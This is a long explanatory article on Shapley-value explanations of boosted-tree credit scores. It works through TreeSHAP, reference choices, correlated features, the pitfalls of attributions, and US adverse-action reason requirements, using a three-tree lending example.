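For the missed payment, S can be any of four sets. The missed payment adds 1.2 if neither of the other features has switched yet, or if only the address has. It adds 2.0 if credit use has switched, with or without the address. The weights are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set with one feature and 1/3 for the set with both. The weighted sum is 1.2/3 + 1.2/6 + 2.0/6 + 2.0/3 = 1.6, as before.

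Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains them by comparing attributions to salaries. The salaries must add up to what the company earned, which here is the gap of 2.9. Two employees who add the same amount to every possible team must get the same pay. For instance, if tree 2 had given its extra 1.3 only to people with both a missed payment and high credit use, each feature would have received 0.65 from it. An employee who never adds anything gets nothing, and the same goes for a feature that never changes the score. Someone who works for two companies gets the sum of the two salaries, which justifies treating the three trees separately.

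Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula using a condition they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not go down. An older method for trees, named after its inventor, Saabas, violates this condition. It uses only one order, that of the questions in the tree. In the fever and cough example, where the risk is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, it gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough. Lundberg, Erion and Lee then added 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough. This made cough the first question in the tree, and its Saabas value fell to 25 although cough had become more important. The Shapley value for cough rose from 30 to 35.

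Banzhaf values, an alternative to Shapley values from voting theory, give every set S the same weight. Nadel and Wettenstein explain that these values meet all the Shapley conditions except that they need not add up to the total. For applicant A, they would be the same as the Shapley values: 1.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The two methods can differ only when three or more features interact, which cannot happen in the three-tree model but is likely in one with nine questions per tree.

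The proof that there is only one solution assumes that v is already known, so it doesn't settle what the score should be when a feature is "absent". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they replace the absent feature. Some use a fixed reference value, some use values from other people in the data, and some use only values from people who resemble the person in question. All eight use the same formula, but they can give different attributions for the same score. "The Shapley value of the missed payment" is therefore an incomplete description unless the comparison is also given.

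### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every set

Three features have eight subsets, but the 315 features in Rotterdam's model have 2^315, too many to apply the formula directly. TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, computes the exact Shapley values without listing every subset.

The model is a sum of trees, so the algorithm can handle each tree separately. Within a tree, whether a person reaches a given leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so the algorithm can ignore the other features for that leaf.

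TreeSHAP walks down the tree from the top. At each question, subsets that contain the feature being tested follow applicant A's branch. The others are split between both branches in proportion to the number of past borrowers who took each. TreeSHAP handles all the subsets in one walk by recording only what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each branch. It tracks each size separately because the weights in the formula depend on |S|. At each leaf, it removes each of the path's features from this record in turn to calculate how much of the leaf's value belongs to that feature.

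The running time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the maximum number of leaves per tree and D is the maximum number of questions on a path. The direct method's running time grows in proportion to T × L × 2^M, where M is the number of features. For a model about the size of Rotterdam's, with 500 trees, ten leaves per tree and paths of up to nine questions, T × L × D² is roughly 400,000, which is trivial for a computer. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained one score from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

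Comparing A with one particular person, B, is even simpler. The software takes A and B down the tree together and only has to branch where they would go different ways. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF (2025), gives each leaf a rule for which values must come from A and which from B for a mixed applicant to end up there. It then divides the leaf's value among the features in that rule. This can be done by hand for tree 2.

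| Leaf | Who reaches it | To missed payment | To credit use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1.0 | A's payment record, A's credit use | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +0.2 | B's payment record, A's credit use | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.3 | B's credit use | 0 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The missed payment's contribution from the second leaf is −0.1 because switching to A's record means the applicant no longer gets that leaf's +0.2. Credit use's contribution from the last leaf is +0.3 because switching to A's value avoids that leaf's −0.3.

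WOODELF helps most when there are many scores to explain and many people to compare them with. The original method compares each person with everyone in the reference group, while WOODELF counts how many people in that group share each pattern of answers and does the calculation once per pattern. Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on network-security records, with about three million cases to explain and five million for comparison. They estimated that the standard SHAP package would need eight years. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor.

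The time this pattern counting takes rises steeply with the depth D of the trees. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, reduced the part that grows as 3^D to 2^D, apart from smaller factors, and cut one calculation with trees of depth 12 from 58 minutes to under two. For the original kind of TreeSHAP, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, replaced the record of subset sizes with a calculation at eight fixed points. They have merged it into XGBoost's code for the release after version 3.2.0.

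An official explaining a single score would hardly notice the extra speed, since the 2018 algorithm was already fast enough. Speed matters more to an agency that wants to explain every score it issues or use a large reference group. Nadel and Wettenstein mention that if the reference group has more than 100 people, the standard package uses only the first 100 rows without making this obvious. If the file is in date order, an agency that believes it is comparing a claimant with all claimants may be comparing them with only the 100 oldest cases.

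Some fast methods also lose accuracy through rounding. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the attributions add up to the difference they should explain, and treats a discrepancy above 0.0001 as a failure. Any case-handling system could run the same check on every explanation before an official sees it.

### Two versions with different comparisons

TreeSHAP comes in two versions, and an official usually can't tell from a chart which one produced it. The interventional version, also known as background SHAP, compares A with each person in a chosen reference group and averages the results. The example with B used a group of one. The path-dependent version fills in for an absent feature using the counts of past borrowers stored in the tree, as in the walk described above, so it can't compare A with a chosen group, such as B alone or the applicants the lender accepted.

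Laberge and Pequignot note that the SHAP package uses the interventional version by default when given reference data. Without reference data, it uses the path-dependent version, which Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu describe as the most widely used because it is efficient.

The interventional and path-dependent versions can disagree about the same person. Suppose 300 of the lender's 1,500 past borrowers used more than 70% of their credit, and 200 of those 300 had missed a payment. Each version estimates what tree 2 would give someone with high credit use if their payment record were left out of the calculation. The interventional version, with all 1,500 borrowers as the reference group, uses the overall rate of missed payments, one third, and gets 0.47. The path-dependent version uses only the 300 borrowers who reached the payment question in the tree. Two thirds of them had missed a payment,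 so it gets 0.73.

This changes how tree 2's contribution to A's score divides between the features.

| Method | To missed payment | To credit use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional, all 1,500 borrowers | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Path-dependent | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Path-dependent, with tree 2's questions in the other order | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The bottom row is the most troubling. Tree 2 splits on credit use first, but one could rebuild it to split on missed payments first and still give every applicant the same output. The interventional figures would stay the same, since they depend only on outputs, but the path-dependent figure for the missed payment would rise from 0.16 to 0.42. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu acknowledge as a weakness that equivalent trees can get different explanations. This seems a poor property for a figure that an official may have to defend to an applicant, who could reasonably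 object that the order of the splits had no effect on the decision.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that the two versions differ whenever features are correlated, as missed payments and high credit use are in this example. Nadel and Wettenstein call the interventional version the most accurate, meaning closest to the model's average output when the absent features vary as they do in the whole population. That is a good reason to prefer it for explaining a decision. However, like a partial dependence plot, it relies partly on scoring people who don't exist.

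### Reading a waterfall chart

Officials are most likely to see Shapley values in a waterfall chart, which has one bar per feature between a starting score and the person's score. The chart for A compared with B would show these figures.

| Bar | Contribution | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start: applicant B | | −2.8 |
| One year at address | +0.4 | −2.4 |
| 80% credit use | +0.9 | −1.5 |
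| One missed payment | +1.6 | 0.1 |

Bars to the right show features that raised the score relative to the starting point, and bars to the left show features that lowered it. When the chart compares the person with a group, the starting point is the group's average score.

The running totals are a by-product of the layout. For example, none of the eight kinds of applicant has a score of −1.5. Software usually sorts the bars by size, and their order is unrelated to the order in which the model uses the features. With 315 features, the chart has to combine most of them into a single bar. If that bar is short, the combined features may have had little effect, or large effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

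The chart doesn't normally include the lender's threshold of −1.0. An official should add it, because otherwise the chart shows only why A scores higher than B, and A could score higher and still get the loan.

The bars are in log-odds and can't be converted one by one to probabilities, because the change in percentage points depends on where a bar sits in the chart. In the last row of the table above, the missed payment raises the probability from 18.2% to 52.5%, or 34 percentage points. If the chart put the missed payment straight after the start, the same 1.6 in log-odds would raise it from 5.7% to 23.1%, or 17 points.

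One can calculate Shapley values for the probability itself, using the eight probabilities in the table of applicants. They come to 24.9 percentage points for the missed payment, 16.0 for credit use and 5.9 for the address, which add up to the 46.8-point gap between B's 5.7% and A's 52.5%. Rescaling the log-odds values of 1.6, 0.9 and 0.4 to total 46.8 would give different figures of 25.8, 14.5 and 6.5. For a large model the exact calculation is hard, because the probability isn't a sum of the trees' outputs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, say there is no simple exact adjustment and use an approximation, so a chart in percentage points may be slightly off.

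The starting point of a log-odds chart can mislead in a similar way. If the reference group consisted of A and B, their average log-odds would be −1.35, which converts to a probability of 20.6%, but the average of their two probabilities is 29.1%. An official therefore shouldn't describe the starting point as the group's average risk.

Log-odds can be translated simply into odds, because adding log-odds multiplies the odds. The missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 5.0, credit use by 2.5 and the address by 1.5. Together they make A's odds about 18 times B's. These factors are the same in any order. They apply only to odds, and A's probability of default is only about nine times B's. It would be easy to confuse odds with probabilities in a letter to an applicant.

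### Separating out the interactions

A single number per feature doesn't show whether the feature affected the score by itself or in combination with others. The 0.9 for credit use includes both effects. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced alongside TreeSHAP, separate them in a grid that has one value for each feature alone and others for each pair of features.

| | Missed payment | Credit use | Time at address |
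| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Credit use | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Time at address | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The diagonal holds each feature's main effect, and the other cells hold the interactions. The interaction in tree 2 is the output with both of A's values, minus the outputs with only one of them, plus the output with neither: 1.0 − (−0.3) − 0.2 + (−0.3) = 0.8. The method splits this equally between the pair's two cells. Each row adds up to its feature's ordinary Shapley value, and the whole grid adds up to 2.9. Nadel and Wettenstein define the interaction value without the halving, so their software would give 0.8 for the same pair. Readers need to know which definition a grid uses to interpret it correctly.

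With the grid, we can work out what a change to A would do. Lowering credit use removes its main effect of 0.5 and the whole interaction of 0.8, and their total of 1.3 is the true figure. We can't get 1.3 from the ordinary Shapley values. The calculation is exact here because no three features interact.

For a model the size of Rotterdam's, the official would need software to pick out the few pairs of features that matter for the case. Computing the interaction values is feasible with TreeSHAP, which calculates them exactly by running twice for each feature, once with the feature present and once with it absent. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that general-purpose sampling methods would have needed more than three years of processor time to get precise values for one medical dataset with 333 features.

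*Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to groups of three or more features and includes charts to display the results. It also calls for user studies to test whether people understand more when they see these higher-order interactions. That seems the right question, since each extra level makes the explanation more complete but harder to read.

### What the 1.6 means

The Shapley value of 1.6 is the average increase in log-odds from switching B's payment record to A's, taken over all the orders in which B's details could change into A's. A missed payment adds 1.2 for people with low credit use and 2.0 for people with high credit use, so no applicant sees an increase of exactly 1.6.

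A Shapley value describes the model and the comparison. It doesn't show why A missed the payment or whether missing a payment makes people more likely to default. If A missed the payment because of a job loss, the job loss may be the real reason for concern, but the model has no feature for employment, so the missed payment still gets the 1.6. Some versions of Shapley values are designed to reflect causes, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left them out of their comparison because these versions need additional assumptions or models that often don't suit fast production systems.

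An official also cannot use an attribution to predict the effect of a change. Suppose A asks whether paying down the card would be enough to get the loan. Reducing credit use to 70% or less would lower A's score by 1.3, from 0.1 to −1.2, which is below the threshold of −1.0, so the lender would approve the loan. An official who instead subtracted the 0.9 attributed to credit use would get −0.8 and wrongly conclude that paying down the card would not be enough.

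## When do Shapley values give a wrong picture of the model?

Even exactly calculated Shapley values can mislead an official about the model. This usually happens because of the baseline used for comparison, how the data was prepared, or an attempt to answer a question that attributions are unsuited to.

### A different reference person

It is also reasonable to compare applicant A with applicant C, who has no missed payment, uses 75% of the available credit and has lived at the same address for one year. C's log-odds are −2.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = −1.9, so the lender approves the loan. The model treats 75% and 80% credit use alike, so A's and C's scores differ only because of the missed payment.

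| A compared with | Missed payment | Credit use | Time at address | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Applicant C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Someone with a missed payment, 40% use and one year at address | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The lender would approve all three of these people, so a rule such as "compare with somebody we accepted" doesn't determine which one to use. Depending on the choice, the missed payment explains all, most or none of the gap.

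The best reply is that every row is right, because each answers a different question. Credit use doesn't explain why A scored higher than C, but it did play a part in A's refusal, since cutting it to 70% would have lowered the score to −1.2 and got A the loan. If an explanation names its reference, a reader can tell these two questions apart. A chart that only shows a zero next to credit use could lead the reader to conclude that it played no part in the refusal.

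A stated reference can still be a poor choice. A common reference has zero for every feature, which for this lender means no missed payments, no credit use and zero years at the address, like someone who has just moved house. The model treats zero years and one year alike, so A's time at address would get a value of 0 instead of the 0.4 it gets against B. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the all-zero reference did best on a standard test of faithfulness to the model, but its attributions did not agree with those based on real people's data. A group of accepted applicants seems a better default for explaining a refusal, because the result then doesn't depend on one person's circumstances.

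### Correlated features

Suppose a different model gives a score of 1 to anyone who has missed rent and 0 to everyone else. Half the people in the data have missed rent. They all live in one postcode, and nobody else in the data does. The model never uses the postcode. The average score is 0.5, so the Shapley values for someone who missed rent must add up to 0.5.

Interventional Shapley values fill in an absent feature with values from the whole reference group. If only the postcode is known, the expected score is still 0.5, so the postcode gets 0 and missed rent gets 0.5.

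Conditional Shapley values fill in an absent feature using only people who match on the known ones. Everyone in the postcode has missed rent, so knowing the postcode alone raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25.

An official who saw 0.25 for postcode would wrongly conclude that the lender scores people by where they live. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), Janzing and colleagues, and separately Merrick and Taly, showed that conditional values can give large attributions to irrelevant features. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that interventional values always give zero to a feature the model doesn't use. Conditional values are guaranteed to do so only if that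 feature is independent of the others.

The argument for conditional values is that they describe the data, in which the postcode carries the same information as the rent record. Every person with a high score lives in one neighbourhood, so an interventional chart showing zero for postcode would not help an inquiry into whether refusals fall on that neighbourhood.

The correlation matters for interventional values too, since they depend partly on how the model would score kinds of people who aren't in the data. If it would give x to someone who missed rent but lives elsewhere, and y to someone in the postcode who always paid, the interventional formula gives 0.25 + (x − y)/4 to missed rent and 0.25 − (x − y)/4 to postcode. The data can't determine x or y, because it includes neither kind of person.

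| Model | x | y | Missed rent | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only missed rent | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uses mostly missed rent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Uses only postcode | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each real person gets the same score from all three of these models. A split on either feature reduces the training error equally, so which feature a boosted-tree model uses can depend on how the software breaks ties. Conditional Shapley values would be 0.25 for each feature in all three models.

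Researchers describe this dispute as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and Filom and colleagues say the right choice depends on the application. Others doubt that there is always a right choice. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi give a case where SHAP and another attribution method differ and it is unclear which is correct. They also report that Kumar and colleagues give simple examples in which SHAP's results conflict with people's intuitions.

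The interventional version still seems better for explaining one decision, because the procedure the lender applied ignored postcodes. An agency checking its model for indirect discrimination would do better to compare outcomes between postcodes directly than to rely on attributions.

Another option is to give correlated features a joint attribution. Missed rent and postcode together get 0.5 under both versions, whichever of the three models is used. Filom and colleagues cite evidence that grouping features makes attributions more stable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. However, the applicant can't tell from a joint figure which of the two features the model used.

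### The same scores from different trees

Reversing the order of the questions in tree 2 changed applicant A's path-dependent Shapley values, the kind TreeSHAP produces without reference data. Such a reordering can even change which feature ranks first.

Filom and colleagues, who worked at the American lender Discover Financial Services, built an example with two features, X1 and X2. The output is 2.03 if X2 is negative. If X2 is positive, the output is 1 when X1 is negative and 2 when X1 is positive. One tree splits on X2 first and another on X1 first, but both give the same output for every case.

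For the 27% of cases where X1 is negative and X2 is positive, the figures work out as follows.

| Method | X1 | X2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about X2 first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about X1 first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

So the most important feature changes with the order of the questions. The two trees in the example were designed to be almost exactly equal on the measures that fitting procedures use to choose splits, so we can't dismiss the problem by assuming that the procedure will keep the better tree.

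The same thing can happen to a whole boosted-tree model, since its path-dependent values are the sums of the values for its trees. In the three-tree model, for example, trees 1 and 2 could be merged into a single tree that splits on credit use first and then on missed payments. Its leaves would be 1.8 for high use with a missed payment, 0.5 for low use with one, −0.2 for high use without one and −0.7 for low use without one. All eight kinds of applicant would keep their scores.

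| Version of the model | Missed payment | Credit use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original three trees | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Tree 2 asks about missed payments first | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Trees 1 and 2 merged, credit use first | 0.76 | 1.13 |

These are path-dependent values for applicant A, based on the same 1,500 past borrowers as before. The missed payment is barely ahead in the original, well ahead in the second version and clearly behind in the merged one. The interventional values are 1.09 and 0.80 in every version.

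Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent Shapley values don't converge to either the interventional or the conditional ones, even with a very large training set. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes this to a hidden assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the other features.

The path-dependent version remains convenient because interventional values need a reference sample, and a small sample makes them imprecise. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP documentation recommends a sample of between 100 and 1,000 people. They also offer a method that needs no sample for models such as those built by CatBoost, in which every question on a given level of a tree is the same. It uses counts already stored in the trees to calculate the interventional values for the whole training set, and saves them in tables. With these options,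 a lender has little excuse for sending applicants figures that depend on the layout of its trees.

### What an attribution can't tell you about a change

When applicant A is compared with applicant C, A's credit use gets an attribution of 0, but lowering it would have got A the loan. Even experienced researchers can easily take a zero to mean that a feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

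An attribution alone can be worthless for inferring how a model's output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value. This has been proved for every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The first is that the attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the reference average. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

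The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the small range in question, and at least part of the reference group has such values.
- The family of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour inside the small range that the person wants to detect, the family must include every model that behaves that way there and follows a continuous function made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

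Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour inside the range, some model in the family has both. If a rule uses the attribution to guess which of two behaviours a model has, its lowest success rate among models with one behaviour and its lowest among models with the other add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

Boosted trees don't strictly meet the second assumption, because their outputs change in steps rather than along slopes. But the idea behind the proof also works with steps. Here are two possible models whose only input is credit use.

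| Credit use | Output of model 1 | Output of model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% or less | 0 | 0 |
| above 70%, up to 78% | 0 | 2 |
| above 78% | 1 | 1 |

When someone at 80% credit use is compared with someone at 40%, both models give credit use an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. But if the person at 80% pays the card down to 75%, their score falls by 1 in model 1 and rises by 1 in model 2, so the attribution doesn't show whether paying down the card will raise or lower the score.

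Model 2 is odd, and a lender could rule it out by requiring that the score never fall as credit use rises. This is a fair reply to the theorem, which is about the worst case in a rich family of models. With a linear model, for instance, attributions do identify how the output will change. But Bilodeau and colleagues argue that simplicity alone isn't enough to make attributions reliable. They show that for one-feature formulas of the form *a*xⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn at random from a bell curve, the attribution has the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases under mild conditions.

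They also tested real data from five tables, one of them on credit approval, and three sets of images. For each, they trained ten neural networks and checked whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all of the experiments. On some of the tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, did much better. None of the models used boosted trees, and most of the changes they report were within 10% of a feature's range, so this is only indirect evidence about credit or benefits scores.

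Their practical advice carries over more easily. They suggest finding out what a change would do by making the change and running the model again. In general this can take many runs. In one of their examples, reliably detecting whether a model responds to any of ten features takes about 20,000. Boosted trees are much easier to test because their output can change only at a cut-off. A model the size of Rotterdam's has at most 4,500 cut-offs, so 4,501 runs would trace the complete effect of any one feature on one claimant's score. One run is enough to answer applicant A's question about paying down the card.

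### Features that make no difference to the outcome

Time at address gets a Shapley value of 0.4 when we compare A with B, although it never changes a decision in the three-tree model. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, consider results like this sufficient grounds to reject Shapley explanations. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, which is a set of the person's values that fixes the outcome whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be left out. A's only sufficient reason is the missed payment together with high credit use, so A's time at address is irrelevant by this definition.

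This case is easy to answer because the 0.4 explains the score, which does depend on the address, while relevance is about the decision. If we count a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0, the Shapley values for A's refusal compared with B's loan are 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.5 for credit use and 0 for the address.

That reply doesn't work against Marques-Silva and Huang's own example, which already explains an outcome. Their small decision tree has four yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. It gives 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the outcome is 0. The zeros in features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee that outcome by themselves, and feature 1 is the only irrelevant feature. Yet if every combination of inputs is equally common, feature 1 gets the largest attribution, 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

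The 0.17 reflects the fact that setting feature 1 to 0 raises the output on average, even though feature 1 makes no difference in this case, given the other features. If we know only that feature 1 is 0, the average output doubles from 3/16 to 3/8, because the tree never outputs 1 when feature 1 is 1.

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features whose output isn't constant. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest attribution for at least one. The rates are lower when each combination of inputs for each function counts as a separate case. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 105,000 of just over a million cases, or 10%, and had the largest attribution in about one case in 600. None of these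 percentages predicts how often a lender would see the problem, because most of these functions look nothing like a credit model and real inputs are never all equally common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes-or-no features.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a later example that is harder to dismiss. The model uses three features to sort cases into classes numbered 0 to 3. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the class is 1. In a case with the values 1, 0 and 0, feature 1 therefore settles the class by itself, yet its Shapley value is the smallest in magnitude, at −0.04, compared with −0.17 for feature 2 and −0.29 for feature 3.

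This happens because opposite effects cancel. Revealing feature 1 first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, while revealing it last raises the output from 0.5 to 1. This example is open to the objection that class numbers are only labels, and renumbering them would change the attributions but not the model. But the same cancelling could occur in a risk score measured in log-odds, which are real amounts, if a feature raised risk for some people and lowered it for others.

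Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature should get no importance if it can neither keep the outcome in place nor help to change it. This is their answer to the objection that attributions and relevance measure different things. In support, they prove that the smallest changes that alter an outcome never involve an irrelevant feature. For applicant A, those changes are to the missed payment or the credit use.

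Their examples are a good argument against telling people that a large attribution shows what decided their case. But the examples don't show that the attribution is wrong as an average over orderings, which is all the formula computes. An official whose letter to A lists "one year at address" as a factor should know that A would also have been refused after ten years there.

### How the data were prepared

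Somebody has usually processed a person's record before a model or its explanation software receives it, for example by sorting ages into bands or merging small categories. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how this processing affects explanations. They trained XGBoost models on American census records from Virginia, using one set of 46,144 people to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 and another of 25,524 people to predict whether somebody had public health insurance.

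In one set of experiments, researchers changed how the data were prepared and retrained the model each time. For the income data, sorting age into bands moved it by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features for some people. The data have only eight features, but the ranking counts each category of a feature such as race separately. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Age mattered more when there were more bands, which makes sense because wide bands give the model less information about age. The explanations may all be correct, since each describes a different model.

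A more worrying problem is that the explanation can change when the model doesn't. Hwang and colleagues show one person's chart before and after they sorted the ages given to the explanation software into 12 equal bands and replaced each age with the middle age in its band. Age fell from first place to fifth. For the health insurance model, merging the White and Black categories brought the importance of race close to zero. Even so, 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's predicted outcome. People can exploit this sensitivity to make a feature look unimportant.

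The error can arise in the three-tree model. Suppose the explanation software sorts credit use into two bands, up to 50% and above 50%, and the middle value in the upper band is 65%. The software then treats A's 80% as 65%, which is below the model's cut-off of 70%. When it compares A with B, it now attributes 1.2 to the missed payment, 0.4 to time at address and nothing to credit use.

These figures add up to 1.6, which would put A's score at −1.2 instead of 0.1, so the sum check used for rounding errors would also catch this mistake. This check is stricter than the one behind the 98%, which only tests whether the sum falls on the right side of the line. The sum check can't show that a model was trained on badly chosen bands if the explanation is faithful to that model, so reviewers need to see how the data were prepared as well as the chart.

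Splitting a category into many columns causes a milder problem. A feature such as Rotterdam's language code, with 265 possible values, could end up as 265 columns, each with a small attribution. A chart that shows these columns separately can make an influential feature look negligible. Hwang and colleagues add the columns' attributions together to get the total effect of race.

### When explanations disagree

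Two explanations of the same score may list different main factors, sometimes because they use different versions of Shapley values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions and found families whose members tended to rank features alike. No version was best on every measure. Versions that concentrated on a few features were more sensitive to small changes in the inputs, so an official who chooses a version for its short, clear lists may get less stable explanations.

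Different methods can also disagree because they measure different things. LIME suits the questions about small changes that Bilodeau and colleagues tested, but it wouldn't necessarily be better than SHAP at explaining why A scored higher than B.

A disagreement between two equally accurate models is harder to resolve. Hwang and colleagues note that researchers call the existence of many such models the "Rashomon effect". Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants have either missed rent or live in a certain postcode, but not both. The other 980 have both traits or neither. One model refuses everybody who has missed rent, and the other refuses everybody in the postcode, so they disagree only about the 20. If each is right about ten of those, the two models are equally accurate.

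For the other 980 people, the two models make the same decisions, but the reasons differ. If both lenders would refuse someone, one would cite the person's rent and the other their postcode. Each explanation correctly describes the model that made that lender's decision, so neither lender has misled anyone.

The applicant still has a reasonable complaint if the lender picked its model only because of the order in which the software tried the splits. They could contest a wrongly recorded rent payment, but not a postcode. The reason given for the refusal could even change when the lender retrains its model on another few months of data, although the applicant's file is the same. Officials who handle complaints should therefore keep the version of the model that made the decision, along with its explanation, because an explanation from the current model may give a reason that played no part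 in the original refusal.

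## Can Shapley values supply the reasons for refusing credit?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to tell them the main reasons. Lenders usually do this with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "recent missed payment". Shapley values rank the features behind one person's score, so a lender could use them to select reason codes. The lender still has to make several choices between the calculation and the letter to the applicant, and some of those choices change the reasons given.

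### What the law requires

The duty to give reasons for refusing credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, and is much older than boosted trees. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments. Congress wanted people to learn the actual reason, such as their short residence in the area or a recent change of job, and not just that they fell short of the lender's standards.

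Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons they actually used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the closest phrase on a sample form, "insufficient credit references". However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short (CustomsMobile's copy of Regulation B, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026).

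Regulation B discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons for refusing credit and doesn't prescribe a method for finding them, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit research group FinRegLab and Stanford's business school. A lender may compare the refused person with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

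The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. Blattner and colleagues note that the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), told lenders to validate the accuracy of any explanation method that approximates the model, but didn't say how. In its press release for the second, in 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate and specific reasons, and generally can't point to "a broad bucket". For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending behaviour would probably have to give details of that behaviour.

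The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still lists them as withdrawn. The bureau argued that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights, as summarised in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). By the same argument, withdrawing guidance takes no rights away. The passage on bank references was still in Regulation B in August 2026.

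In January 2026 the CFPB withdrew another statement under the same act, but CU Times' *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Noncitizen Borrowers Under ECOA* (2026) shows that it concerned immigration status, not reasons for refusal. The bigger practical change is probably in enforcement. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, so a lender that gives vague reasons now runs less risk of federal action, although its legal duty is the same.

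### Writing the letter to applicant A

The lender first has to choose a reference group. Blattner and colleagues found that some lenders compare a refused applicant with one accepted applicant, either the same one for everybody or one chosen to suit the case, while others use a group of approved borrowers. These choices produce different lists of reasons for applicant A.

| A compared with | Missed payment | Credit use | Time at address | Reasons in order |
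| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted applicants closest to the threshold | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | credit use |
| All 1,500 past borrowers | 1.09 | 0.80 | up to 0.4 | missed payment, credit use, time at address |
| The 1,300 past borrowers whom the model would accept | 1.26 | 0.92 | up to 0.4 | missed payment, credit use, time at address |
| Applicant C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | missed payment |

The accepted applicants closest to the threshold have log-odds of −1.2. Like A, they have a missed payment and a recent move, so they differ from A only in credit use. In the middle rows, the figure for time at address depends on how many borrowers had moved recently, but it can't exceed 0.4.

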